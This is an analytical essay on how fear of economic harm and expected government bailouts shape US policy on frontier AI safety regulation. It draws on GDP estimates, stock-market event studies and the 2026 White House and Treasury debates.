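Officials may spare an industry from regulation even if it has never asked them to. If a safety rule might reduce investment or share prices before an election, a president can see the political risk without hearing from a chief executive. Lobbying reports don't record this fear, so the evidence for it comes mostly from economic statistics, share prices and officials' own words.

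### Structural power

The best-known account of structural power is the political scientist Charles Lindblom's *Politics and Markets* (1977). Lindblom argued that companies in a market economy decide how much to invest and how many people to hire, and that a government can encourage investment and hiring but can't order them. Because voters still blame the government for unemployment, officials have to keep companies willing to invest. Many political scientists had treated business as one interest group among many, alongside unions and churches. The New York Review of Books praised the book for making clear that these groups are not equal.

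Lindblom's 1982 article *The Market as Prison* compares the mechanism to an automatic punishment. When a reform makes investment less profitable, managers invest less. They needn't intend to punish anyone or even know about each other's decisions. Officials who foresee this drop the reform early, sometimes before writing it down.

In *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule* (1977), the sociologist Fred Block explained that even officials who dislike business behave this way because they need tax revenue and public support, which both depend on what he called business confidence. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* gives the example of Brandenburg, a German state whose social democratic government had to deal with Elon Musk over Tesla's large factory there. Block thought that business confidence constrains officials less during major wars and depressions.

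The theory of structural power can easily overstate how often business gets its way. From the mid-1960s to the late 1970s, Congress passed strict laws on air pollution, workplace safety and consumer products, often against strong business opposition. The political scientist David Vogel, who studied this period in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989), concluded that business tends to lose when the public takes prosperity for granted. Structural power therefore varies with what officials believe regulation would do to the economy.

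Some officials worry about jobs on their own, while others might never have done so without a lobbyist's warning that a rule would destroy them. The two cases are hard to separate in practice. David Sacks has made the economic argument both as an official explaining his own position and as a private investor. *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* (Bove, 2026) reports that, near the end of his time as the White House's AI adviser, he complained to lawmakers and technology leaders about "all the damage that would do to our economic growth" if AI development slowed. In May 2026, two months after he left the post and by then a private investor, Sacks wrote that stopping progress in AI "would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". He made his call to Trump about the executive order later that month.

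Applied to frontier AI, the argument from structural power has four steps:

1. Officials expect voters to judge them on the economy.
2. AI companies account for much of the economy's growth and the stock market's value.
3. Officials expect safety rules to reduce that growth or value.
4. This expectation leads them to weaken, delay or drop safety rules.

### Whether voters reward growth

Officials believe that the economy decides elections. "Polls may show that AI is not popular, but economic growth is," Sacks wrote. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) described Trump as counting on AI to rescue an economy that was "treading water" outside the AI boom.

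Research on American elections partly supports this fear. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels found in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) that the president's party does better in presidential elections when real incomes have grown in the last few months before the vote. But their finding is about income, and AI has so far raised investment and share prices much more than pay.

Republicans lost Congress in the 2026 midterms, along with the Senate seat in South Carolina, despite strong economic growth. Five days before the vote, the Commerce Department reported that the economy had grown at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter, the fastest in a year. On his way to a rally in South Carolina, Trump told reporters that "the country is doing unbelievably well" (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). But in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*,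 the economist Dean Baker (2026) calculated that total wages had risen only 0.6 percent in a year after inflation. He thinks much of the growth in consumption came from richer households spending their stock market gains.

Economic concerns about AI can also lose officials votes. Fortune (2025) reported that anger over household bills, which voters connected with data centres, had helped Democrats win in Virginia and New Jersey the year before the midterms. A politician seeking re-election on the economy could reasonably decide to be tougher on the AI industry. The first step of the argument therefore describes what the White House believed more accurately than how people voted, although a mistaken belief can still shape policy.

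### How much growth depends on AI

Estimates of AI's part in economic growth range from almost nothing to three-quarters. Most of the disagreement is about what to count.

A type of spending contributes to economic growth in proportion to its size and how fast it grows. If spending on AI equipment equals 1 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) and grows by 50 percent in a year, it adds 0.5 percentage points to GDP growth. If half the equipment is imported, it adds only 0.25 points, because GDP measures what a country produces and statisticians subtract imports.

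In November 2025, Sacks cited a Wall Street Journal report that AI investment had made up nearly half of GDP growth in the first half of that year. He warned that a reversal would risk a recession and added, "We can't afford to go backwards," according to Asianet Newsable. He denied that this was an argument for a bailout.

Josh Bivens, chief economist of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, examined the same half-year in EPI's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S*. He counted the kinds of investment that AI might plausibly increase: data centre and power construction, information processing equipment, software, and research and development. Together they contributed 0.76 percentage points of the economy's annual growth rate of about 1.6 percent, or nearly half.

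Bivens disagrees with Sacks about how much of this investment's contribution to growth is due to AI. The same kinds of investment added 0.4 points in an average year from 2007 to 2019, before the AI boom, because companies always buy computers and software. Only the extra 0.35 points or so can be due to AI, which is less than a quarter of the growth. Bivens also guesses that a third or more of the equipment was imported. If a third of the extra spending went on imports, AI's share of growth falls to about 15 percent.

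That may be too low, because business investment outside these categories was shrinking. Without AI, spending on computers and software might also have fallen below its usual level. Bivens also partly agrees with Sacks about the danger. He estimates that the extra investment and shareholder spending, rounded up generously, came close to 1 percent of GDP, and that losing both suddenly could come close to causing a recession. Sacks's warning about a recession is better supported than his figure of one half.

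AI investment has grown since then. Spending on information processing equipment, software, and research and development contributed 1.52 points of the 2.0 percent growth in the first quarter of 2026, according to Bove. Sacks later based his claim that AI made up 75 percent of growth on this figure. The figure counts all software and all research, including research in a drug company's laboratories. It also isn't an ordinary share, because other parts of the economy subtracted from growth. Consumer spending contributed another 1.08 points, or 54 percent by the same method, so the two add up to 130 percent.

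Business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent in the third quarter. Investment in information processing equipment grew at 37.4 percent and in software at 9.6 percent (Wiseman (2026), *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). But imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth as investment in computers and software added, according to the economist Menzie Chinn's analysis of revised data (Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026)). By this measure, AI's net contribution was close to zero, though Chinn's figures leave out the construction of data centres and power stations, which employs Americans.

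Other estimates fall in between. The bank ING attributed about a third of growth in 2026 to AI investment, according to ABC News' *How important is AI to the stock market?* (2026). Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, put the contribution at about 1.3 percentage points in November, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).

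None of these figures shows how much growth the country would lose if AI investment fell. Baker points out that the boom takes construction workers away from other projects, and that investment in structures other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025. Housebuilding fell at an annual rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter. If companies built fewer data centres, some of those workers would build houses instead, and interest rates might fall.

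Sacks fairly replies that investment figures include the cost of building data centres but not what people produce with them (Stocktwits' *AI Spending Surge Could Add 3% To US GDP*). The White House's annual economic report made a similar case in April. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicted "a new wave of profound economic transformation" from generative AI. That benefit may be much larger than the construction boom, but it lies mostly in the future, and a rule that delayed a model by a month would postpone some of it rather than destroy it.

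### How much wealth depends on AI

The stock market depends on AI more than GDP does. In autumn 2025, JPMorgan estimated that about 30 AI-linked companies made up 44 percent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. That figure somewhat overstates the dependence because it includes the whole value of companies such as Microsoft, which would still sell office software if AI fell short of expectations. By mid-September 2026, the index had risen 11 percent for the year and shares of the chip designer AMD had risen 155 percent, according to ABC News. Nvidia was the most valuable company in the world.

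Share prices affect the wider economy because people spend more when they feel richer. Share prices stood at about 40 times company earnings, and Bivens estimates what would happen if they fell to 30 times, nearer the historical average. Households own about $40 trillion in shares, so they would lose $10 trillion. People typically cut their spending by about two cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose, so total spending would fall by $200 billion, or about 0.65 percent of GDP. That would seriously slow growth but would probably not cause a recession by itself.

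Frontier developers account for only part of this wealth. Anthropic and OpenAI had not listed their shares when these figures came out. The gains have mostly gone to companies that sell to developers, such as chip designers, or that build data centres. But these companies depend on developers' orders, so an official who wants to regulate five developers may reasonably worry about the effect on hundreds of other companies.

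AI supports a great deal of American investment and stock market wealth, though less domestic production than Sacks's figures suggest, so the second step of the argument is mostly right.

### What investors expect a slowdown to cost

Economists can use share prices to estimate how much a rule would cost companies, because investors lose money if they guess badly. The method, called an event study, compares how a share's price moved on the day of some news with how it would normally have moved.

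Suppose the whole market falls 0.5 percent on the day a government announces a safety rule. One AI company's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market, a ratio economists call beta, so they should fall 0.6 percent. They fall 2.6 percent instead, and the other 2.0 percentage points are abnormal. If the company is worth $4 trillion, investors have cut its value by $80 billion because of the rule, provided nothing else affected the company that day.

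The size of the fall also depends on how much more likely the rule now seems. If investors previously thought it impossible and now give it a 10 percent chance, a 2 percent fall means they expect the rule itself to cost the company 20 percent of its value. If they were already certain the rule would pass, its announcement might not move the price.

Investors had a chance to react to something much harsher than a testing rule in September 2026. On Saturday the 12th, Dario Amodei called for stronger safety measures and a slowdown in model development. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him. On Monday, AI shares fell in Asia, Europe and the United States, but not all of them. These changes come from Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, from The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026), and from 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌*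 (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's reporting:

| Company | Connection to AI | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | One of OpenAI's largest investors | Down 10% |
| SK Hynix | Makes memory chips | Down over 6% at the close |
| AMD | Designs AI chips | Down 4% at the close |
| Nvidia | Designs AI chips | Down 3.3% at the close |
| Amazon | Runs data centres and owns part of Anthropic | Down about 1.6% in the morning |
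| Meta | Builds data centres and trains models | Up about 1.4% in the morning |
| Microsoft | Builds data centres | Up 1.6% in the morning |
| Alphabet (Google) | Builds data centres and trains frontier models | Up almost 2% in the morning |

A rough event study can separate Nvidia's loss from the wider market's. A fund that tracks the technology-heavy Nasdaq index closed down 0.5 percent. If Nvidia usually moves 1.5 times as much as the Nasdaq, it should have fallen 0.75 percent, so about 2.5 percentage points of its fall were abnormal. Nvidia was worth roughly $5 trillion, which makes the abnormal loss nearly $130 billion. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq fell 1 percent, which would reduce Nvidia's abnormal loss to $90 billion.

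Either figure could be too high, because investors got a lot of other bad news that day. Roytburg mentions oil above $108 a barrel, a ten-year government bond yield of 5 percent, and growing expectations that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that week. The figures could also be too low. AI companies make up much of the Nasdaq, so the calls for a slowdown probably pulled down the index used for comparison. Trump also attacked the safety warnings that day, which may have reassured some investors.

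Higher oil prices and interest rates can't easily explain the gains of Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, so those gains are more informative than Nvidia's loss. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that in a slowdown these companies could stop building data centres and "just digest what they have". Their revenue would keep growing while their costs fell, but their suppliers would lose orders. Investors thus seem to have expected a slowdown to hurt chip sellers and possibly help some model developers. SoftBank's fall suggests that they were less hopeful about OpenAI, which is still using outside funding to grow.

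Even the losses were small relative to the economy. By Bivens's rule of two cents per dollar, $130 billion in lost share value would reduce spending by $2.6 billion, less than 0.01 percent of GDP. Four days later, ABC News reported that the stock market had "barely blinked" all year. Luria said one reason for the mild reaction was that no company had announced that it would stop training models, and until they did, "they're not actually slowing down".

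Market reactions to political news have been just as hard to interpret. US shares rose on 4 November, when projections gave Democrats both chambers of Congress, although some technology shares fell. The market dropped the next day. Clem Chambers, a financial commentator, then predicted that US stocks would fall 30 to 40 percent if substantial restrictions on AI became policy (EconoTimes' *Chambers Says AI Curbs Could Put U.S. Stocks at Risk* (2026)). Price movements so far don't support a number that large. Ivan Feinseth, a market analyst at Tigress Financial, told ABC News that regulation was one of his concerns about the sector, but that he was trying to distinguish "a concern" from "a catastrophe".

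The third step of the argument is about officials' expectations, though, and officials can be more pessimistic than investors. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), Trump asked why chief executives would want regulations that could cripple their own companies. Investors were buying shares in Google and Meta that day.

### The White House debate of September 2026

Trump publicly gave economic reasons for his position. On 14 September he phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, during Huang's on-stage interview at a technology conference. Trump told the audience that data centres "make people wealthy" and called AI "the oil of the next 20 to 25 years", according to The Jerusalem Post's *'China, Democrats hoax'*.

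People inside the administration reportedly described the same motive in private. The New York Times reported that Trump's combative public stance was really about markets and that he feared a pause in AI could bring down the wider economy. This is the most direct evidence for the fourth step of the argument, but it comes from unnamed insiders, and the summary in Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026) is imprecise in places. It says the executive order Sacks opposed in May would have "forced" new systems through safety checks, but the leaked draft made the checks voluntary. According to the same report, Sacks did much to shape Trump's thinking. If so, Trump's fear for the economy came partly from lobbying.

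Trump had other motives too. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) attributes Trump's refusal to slow AI mainly to competition with China. Basu lists the booming stock market as one of several reasons AI appeals to Trump, along with the race with China, technology executives who compete for his attention, and data centres as monuments to growth.

Other officials drew different conclusions from the same economic facts. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), citing The Atlantic, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, seemed open to regulation, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the government to stay out of the way. Bessent's position fits poorly with the theory that fear of harming markets discourages regulation, because he is the official most directly responsible for financial markets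 and should have been among the most afraid of upsetting them.

Fear for the economy can also be a reason to regulate. Fortune (2026) reported that after the Mythos announcement, officials worried that some banks had much weaker cybersecurity than others. The Information reported that fears of such models had spread from banking executives to intelligence agencies and upset Trump's plans for light regulation. A cyberattack that closed a large bank could do more damage to markets than a 30-day review.

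After several AI failures over the summer, some people in the administration who had once championed unregulated growth no longer laughed at the idea of AI-enabled cyberattacks or biological threats, according to Raw Story's account of the Times report. Trump was calling the risks a hoax, but Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reports that senior officials had been meeting almost daily to discuss possible guardrails.

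### How Trump's statements changed

On 14 September Trump wrote that fears of AI destroying humanity were a "HOAX" and that efforts to limit the technology were part of a "SICK conspiracy" (ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026)). He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Later that month he still wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted this position even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

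Within days, on 29 September, Trump announced the voluntary accord with six executives (AP, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). On 4 October he announced a task force on AI under the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" to manage carefully, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

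Fear for the economy can't explain why Trump's tone softened, because the economy depended on AI just as much in November as in September. The election, the public's anger at the industry and his own staff's worries are more likely causes. Economic fear is consistent with his continued rejection of binding rules, which might have cost the companies a lot, and his acceptance of a task force, a voluntary accord and the word "guardrails", which didn't. But a president who cared only about beating China, or who simply disliked regulation, would have made the same choices.

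The timing also counts against a purely economic explanation, because Trump's policy came before most of the economic dependence on AI that supposedly caused it. He signed his first order promising a light touch in January 2025, before the jump in AI investment that Bivens found in the first half of that year. According to The Information, Trump asked Sacks at the signing whether the order would take the country to the forefront, and Sacks replied, "We got to win." AI shares had already risen a great deal by then, so some economic motive is possible.

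California and New York have passed frontier safety laws, but Congress hasn't. This is hard to explain by fear of losing investment, which should deter state legislators more than members of Congress. A company can threaten to build its next data centre across a state border much more easily than it can threaten to leave the United States. Part of the reason the states acted first may be that a developer can't escape California's SB 53 by moving its computers elsewhere.

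Fear of harming the economy probably contributed to Trump's refusal to back a slowdown in September. He and his advisers said so repeatedly, and a real slowdown could be expensive. The evidence that this fear stopped cheaper safety rules is much weaker.

### Rules that protect growth and rules that investors ignore

Even an official who cares only about growth has reasons to want some safety rules. Suppose a serious AI accident would reduce the sector's value by $2 trillion, and a testing rule lowers that risk from 3 percent a year to 2 percent. The rule saves shareholders an average of $20 billion a year. If it costs the companies $5 billion a year, it makes the sector more valuable. The companies might not do the same testing voluntarily, because each would pay the full cost of its own tests but bear only part of the losses from an accident.

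Boeing shows how a failure of safety regulation can damage a national economy. The US aviation regulator had delegated much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and Boeing stopped making it for several months. Steven Mnuchin, then Treasury secretary, said this could reduce US growth in 2020 by as much as half a percentage point. That is more than the extra growth Bivens attributed to AI investment in early 2025.

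Officials still have an incentive to avoid the rule. Its drawbacks appear immediately, perhaps in a headline about falling chip shares, while officials will get no credit for preventing an accident that might have happened under their successor anyway. This incentive was weaker than usual in the September debate because the Mythos announcement and the summer's failures had made an accident easier to imagine. Mike Loukas, who runs the investment firm TrueMark, acknowledged to ABC News that leaving the risks unaddressed could also hurt the market.

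Investors may not react at all to modest duties on AI developers. The Nasdaq rose by about half a percent on 29 September 2025, the day Governor Newsom signed SB 53. This is weak evidence, since many investors expected him to sign and most were probably focused on other things. But it would be surprising if they had cared much about a law that carries such small penalties and gives the state no power to stop a release.

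The cost to markets depends on the rule. A mandatory pause in training would cut chip orders and could noticeably slow growth. Licensing before release might do the same if reviews were slow. Incident reports, published safety plans and outside audits cost very little compared with what these companies spend on computing. An official who opposes them on economic grounds is either badly informed about their cost or worried that stricter rules will follow.

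## Expectation of a government rescue

Officials who fear a collapse in AI investment might spend public money to prevent one. Investors know this, and their guesses about whether a rescue will come can affect how much AI companies borrow long before any company asks for help.

A company is too big to fail if officials believe its collapse would do so much damage that they would rather rescue it. They may believe this for reasons other than the company's size. In 1971, Congress guaranteed $250 million in loans to the aircraft maker Lockheed because the armed forces depended on it, rather than to prevent a panic.

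An implicit guarantee is a rescue that investors expect even though no law promises it. The best-known case involved Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which bought and packaged a large share of American mortgages. The government did not formally guarantee their bonds, but investors lent to them at rates close to what the government itself paid. In September 2008 the government took over both companies, and the bondholders lost nothing.

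Economists worry about implicit guarantees because of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss.

### Rescue, support and leniency

People who argue about an "AI bailout" often mean different policies. A rescue keeps a failing company alive or repays its creditors. Support for investment makes data centres cheaper or easier to build, whether or not any company is failing. Leniency spares developers from safety rules. A rescue need not include leniency, since a government could lend to a failing developer on condition that it accept stricter inspection.

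In November 2026 Congress was considering the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), a bill to speed up permits. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) describe it as full of giveaways to the AI sector in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*. Raskin (2026) objects in *The AI Bailout begins with BAAJA* that it would remove environmental laws that give the public a say in where data centres go. These may be good reasons to oppose the bill, but it would support investment rather than repay anyone's debts. So would much of the help listed in AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms*, such as a $1 billion federal loan to reopen the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will power Microsoft's data centres.

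There is a reasonable case for using "bailout" more broadly. In 1991 the legal scholar Cheryl Block distinguished overt bailouts, such as loan guarantees, from covert ones, such as tax relief or exemptions from regulation. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report by the anti-monopoly group Open Markets Institute, uses Block's distinction and gives an example in which leniency served as a rescue. Around 1980, rising interest rates threatened many savings and loan associations, which made about half of American home loans. The government gave them tax breaks and loosened the rules against risky lending. They made riskier loans, but many associations still failed, and the clean-up cost taxpayers $160 billion.

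This case is the closest precedent for the fear that a government will relax rules to keep AI developers in business. But the rules in that case limited financial risk, and relaxing them made the rescue more expensive. Relaxing a rule on model testing would save a developer very little money.

### How an expected rescue encourages borrowing

Suppose an AI company wants to borrow $10 billion for a year to build a data centre. There is a 10 percent chance that the company will fail, in which case its lenders will recover only $4 billion. They could earn 4 percent on government bonds instead, so they want to get back $10.4 billion on average. To do so they must charge about 11.1 percent interest:

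0.90 × $11.11 billion + 0.10 × $4 billion = $10.4 billion

Now suppose the lenders think that, if the company fails, there is an even chance that the government will repay them in full. Their chance of a loss falls to 5 percent, and they can charge about 7.4 percent:

0.95 × $10.74 billion + 0.05 × $4 billion = $10.4 billion

If the data centre will earn 9 percent as long as the company survives, the company will build it at the lower rate but not at the higher one. After allowing for the chance of failure, however, the data centre returns only 2.1 percent on average, less than a government bond. The expected rescue makes a bad investment profitable for the company, at an average cost to taxpayers of about $340 million, even though the government hasn't promised a rescue and no one has lobbied for one.

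Lenders also have less reason to check what the company does with the money, and companies may save less for a crisis. The Open Markets Institute points out that American airlines, which Congress had rescued after the September 2001 attacks, spent 96 percent of their free cash flow on dividends and share buybacks in the decade before the pandemic, when they were rescued again. It is hard to know how much more they would have saved if they had not expected a rescue.

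Bond yields roughly indicate whether lenders expect the government to rescue AI companies. Bonds that CoreWeave issued in June 2026 at a yield of 9.675 percent were yielding about 15 percent by mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). CoreWeave rents out AI chips and had $35.6 billion of debt. Lenders who were confident of a rescue would not have demanded 10 percentage points more than the US government was paying. They may still have thought a rescue possible, since the yield could have been even higher otherwise. Lenders might also think a rescue more likely for OpenAI or Anthropic than for CoreWeave, which is a supplier.

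### OpenAI and the federal "backstop"

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company wanted banks, private equity firms and perhaps the government to help finance its chips. She spoke of a federal "backstop", a guarantee that would reduce the cost of loans and let the company borrow more against its chips. The mechanism is the same as in the example above, except that the guarantee would have been explicit.

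Friar retracted the remark within hours. She wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point that government should play its part in building up American industry. The next day Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He acknowledged that the company had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States. David Sacks, then at the White House, ruled out any federal bailout for AI. He said the country had at least five major frontier companies, so others would replace one that failed. But he said the administration wanted to make it easier to get permits and generate power.

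Friar had asked for a loan guarantee to support investment, but a guarantee is also a promise of rescue, since the government pays only if the borrower can't. Sacks turned down the guarantee and offered other kinds of support.

In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, the policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that a rescue was ever OpenAI's main aim. He thinks the company gains more from seeming too big to fail, because this reassures the investors and foreign governments that sign deals with it. It also gives officials a reason to keep supporting the industry, since they won't want to preside over a stock market crash. On this view, Friar's remark was a blunder, because it forced the White House to refuse a rescue in public and made it harder to maintain a useful ambiguity about whether one would come. Leicht infers these motives from OpenAI's interests, without internal evidence. Still, his argument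 identifies one way an expected rescue could weaken regulation, since an official who thinks the government would have to pay for OpenAI's failure has a financial reason to oppose anything that might make failure more likely.

Sacks's refusal may not bind anyone in a crisis. On 29 September 2008 the House of Representatives voted down the very unpopular bank rescue. The Dow Jones fell about 7 percent that day, and the House passed an amended bill four days later. Opposition to an AI rescue is now strong on both the left and the right. The Revolving Door Project asked Democrats to rule one out under any circumstances in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026). Horowitz (2026) warned in the conservative outlet Blaze Media that Washington was drifting back towards "too big to fail", in an article titled *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout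 problem*. Promises to refuse a rescue should make lenders more cautious, but members of Congress will be free to change their minds when share prices are falling.

### What the Treasury said in private and in public

In July 2026 the news outlet NOTUS obtained a draft report on the dangers of an AI bubble. Career analysts at the Treasury had written it for Secretary Scott Bessent, Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh and other financial regulators. According to NOTUS's *Treasury Has an Internal Report Warning About the Dangers*, the draft had been pending formal approval for weeks.

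The analysts compared AI companies with the internet companies whose shares collapsed in the early 2000s. They found that many leading AI companies were more mature and profitable and had healthier balance sheets, so they expected less of an immediate crash. But AI companies were more deeply embedded in the economy. If AI companies failed to grow as fast as promised, the analysts expected slower economic growth and losses for private lenders, chip makers, cloud providers and electric utilities. Ordinary investors had put less into AI than into the internet boom, so more of the losses would fall on the large institutions that the financial system depends on.

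A Treasury spokesperson dismissed the findings as unvetted and said the department's official position was that AI would drive a "new Golden Age". Senate Democrats, led by Elizabeth Warren, had been asking for such an analysis. In a January letter to Bessent (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), senators complained that AI companies were borrowing "staggering sums" in opaque debt markets.

On 21 October Bessent told a private conference of investors in New York, "I don't see a systemic problem." Systemic risk is the danger that one failure will disable the wider financial system. Bessent rejected the comparison with the internet bubble, pointing to the leading companies' profits and their founders' and executives' large stakes, according to Hedgeweek's *Bessent dismisses systemic AI risks at private hedge fund investor gathering* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. The organisers charged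 at least $7,500 a ticket and excluded journalists. The Treasury responded to criticism of this by saying that Bessent had made the same points in public. Technology shares were falling around the world that week, and Meta's dropped sharply after it spent more cash than it earned, according to Ruberry's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* (2026).

A week later Bessent told CNBC that the Treasury was monitoring AI financing but that he didn't consider it a problem at all. According to 董's Chinese report on the interview, *贝森特“安抚华尔街*, Bessent also called companies like CoreWeave a small part of the sector.

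Like Bessent, the analysts expected a gradual slowdown rather than a sudden crash, so they disagree with him less than the headlines suggest. The previous autumn, Federal Reserve official Philip Jefferson saw no hallmarks of the internet bubble and his colleague Lisa Cook saw no repeat of the risks that led to the 2008 crisis, though both promised to watch the borrowing (Treasury Today, 2025). A Treasury secretary's reassurance is weak evidence, because if he were worried, saying so could start the sell-off he feared and might make investors more confident of a rescue.

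His position is hard to reconcile with Trump's reported fear that a pause in AI would hurt the economy. If AI companies pose no systemic risk, the government can't justify exempting them from safety rules by arguing that the rules would endanger the financial system.

### Whether a developer would fail like a bank

A failing bank spreads losses quickly because it owes money that depositors can demand at any time. If they fear that the bank will fail, they withdraw their savings, and the bank has to sell assets at low prices to pay them. Those sales reduce the value of similar assets at other banks, whose depositors then worry too. Businesses with money in a failed bank may also be unable to pay their staff.

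Losses from an AI developer's failure would spread through investments, contracts and loans, since it has no depositors. Anthropic's $800 billion of computing commitments, for example, are about six times the cash the company had when it filed to list its shares. If it failed, Google and Amazon would lose the value of their stakes and much of the revenue they expect from selling it computing power. Holders of the notes that finance its chips might not be repaid in full. Companies building data centres for it would have to find other tenants, perhaps at lower rents, and some would struggle to repay their lenders.

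Circular financing makes such losses harder to foresee. If a chip designer invests $10 billion in a developer and the developer spends the money on the designer's chips, the designer reports $10 billion of sales even though no outside customer has paid for AI. If the developer then fails, the designer loses its investment and a customer whose orders had made its business look stronger than it was.

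Borrowing matters more for the financial system than shared ownership does. West (2026) told the Senate in June 2026 that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend about $700 billion on data centres that year. Morgan Stanley forecast that large technology companies would spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 but generate only half of that in cash, leaving about $1.5 trillion to raise elsewhere. Some of this debt is hard to see. Meta raised $30 billion for one data centre through a separate company, which keeps the loan off Meta's balance sheet. Much of the rest comes from private credit funds, which lend money from insurers and pension funds and disclose less than banks do.

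Once Anthropic and OpenAI are listed on the stock market and index funds and retirement accounts hold their shares, far more voters will lose money if either company fails, so Congress will be under more pressure to help. A fall in the share price can't cause a bank-style run, because shareholders can't demand their money back from the company. Listing also requires a company to publish its accounts, which should help lenders notice trouble earlier.

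Open Markets Institute concludes that "tech companies are not banks" and can go through ordinary bankruptcy, in which a court freezes creditors' claims while the company reorganises or sells its assets. That seems right about the developers, but it doesn't settle whether their lenders would be safe. The insurer AIG was not a bank either, but the Federal Reserve rescued it in 2008 because so many banks relied on its promises to pay. A collapse in AI investment could put private credit funds or insurers in a similar position. Officials might then need to protect the financial system from those lenders' failure, but they wouldn't need to save the developer.

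Sacks's claim that other companies would replace a failed developer holds if the developer fails because of its own mistakes. It is much less reassuring if investors have lost faith in AI as a whole. Leicht finds it hard to see how OpenAI could collapse without much of the industry collapsing too.

### Bankruptcy, support or nationalisation

The Open Markets Institute wants the government to let AI companies fail and to spend public money on workers, retirees and electricity customers rather than on a rescue. It also wants to stop the largest technology companies from buying OpenAI, Anthropic or the smaller cloud companies cheaply afterwards. In the longer term, it wants to ban circular deals that inflate earnings and make companies report the debts they now keep in separate entities.

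This plan would do the most to reduce moral hazard, because neither shareholders nor lenders could expect to be repaid. But part of the argument for it looks out of date. The report uses figures from March 2026 and treats AI as a technology without a proven economic use, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's revenue since then. The plan also relies on a faster bankruptcy process for large financial institutions, which Congress hasn't enacted. Without one, officials facing a panic might resort to a bailout again.

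Leicht wants the government to reduce the financial risk of building AI in general without protecting any particular company. Faster permits would do this, and so might loan guarantees open to every chip manufacturer. He thinks a rescue is unlikely. Past rescues saved either jobs in politically important states or companies that the armed forces needed, whereas OpenAI employs few people, mostly in California. (Open Markets Institute put its staff at about 4,000, compared with 242,000 at General Motors in 2008.) Other companies could also take over its data centres and staff, and voters dislike AI. A crash would also weaken the claim that AI is strategically vital, since people would ask why something so important couldn't meet its revenue targets.

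His distinction between the industry and the company is sensible but hard to apply, because there are so few frontier developers that a programme for the whole industry mostly benefits the same few companies. The company with the most debt gains the most from cheaper loans.

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, by Schneier and Sanders (August 2026), proposes that the government take over the two companies if investors abandon them, rather than let them fail. The government would split each company in two. A national laboratory overseen by Congress would develop the models, and a public utility would run the computers. Executives and investors would get no generous payout, and researchers would earn civil service salaries.

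A takeover on these terms would create little moral hazard among shareholders, but Schneier and Sanders don't explain what lenders would get. If the government repaid a nationalised developer's debts in full, it would confirm the implicit guarantee for other lenders to AI companies. The cost could also be enormous. Anthropic's computing commitments are about four times the $200 billion federal research portfolio that Schneier and Sanders cite as evidence that Congress could manage the task. A bankruptcy court could cancel many of those commitments, however.

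Nationalisation would affect safety rules more directly than the other plans. A public laboratory could slow down without disappointing investors, and its managers would have no trade secrets to keep from the government. But the government would then both develop frontier models and judge whether they were safe, and a president who wanted to beat China could order the laboratory to go faster.

### Whether public shareholding would strengthen oversight

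The government could also buy shares in developers that aren't failing. Trump has suggested this as a way for the public to benefit from AI's growth. By June 2026, Bessent and another Cabinet member had discussed how to structure such stakes, according to Mueller (2026) in *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*. Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, objects from the right that government stakes would concentrate more power in Washington.

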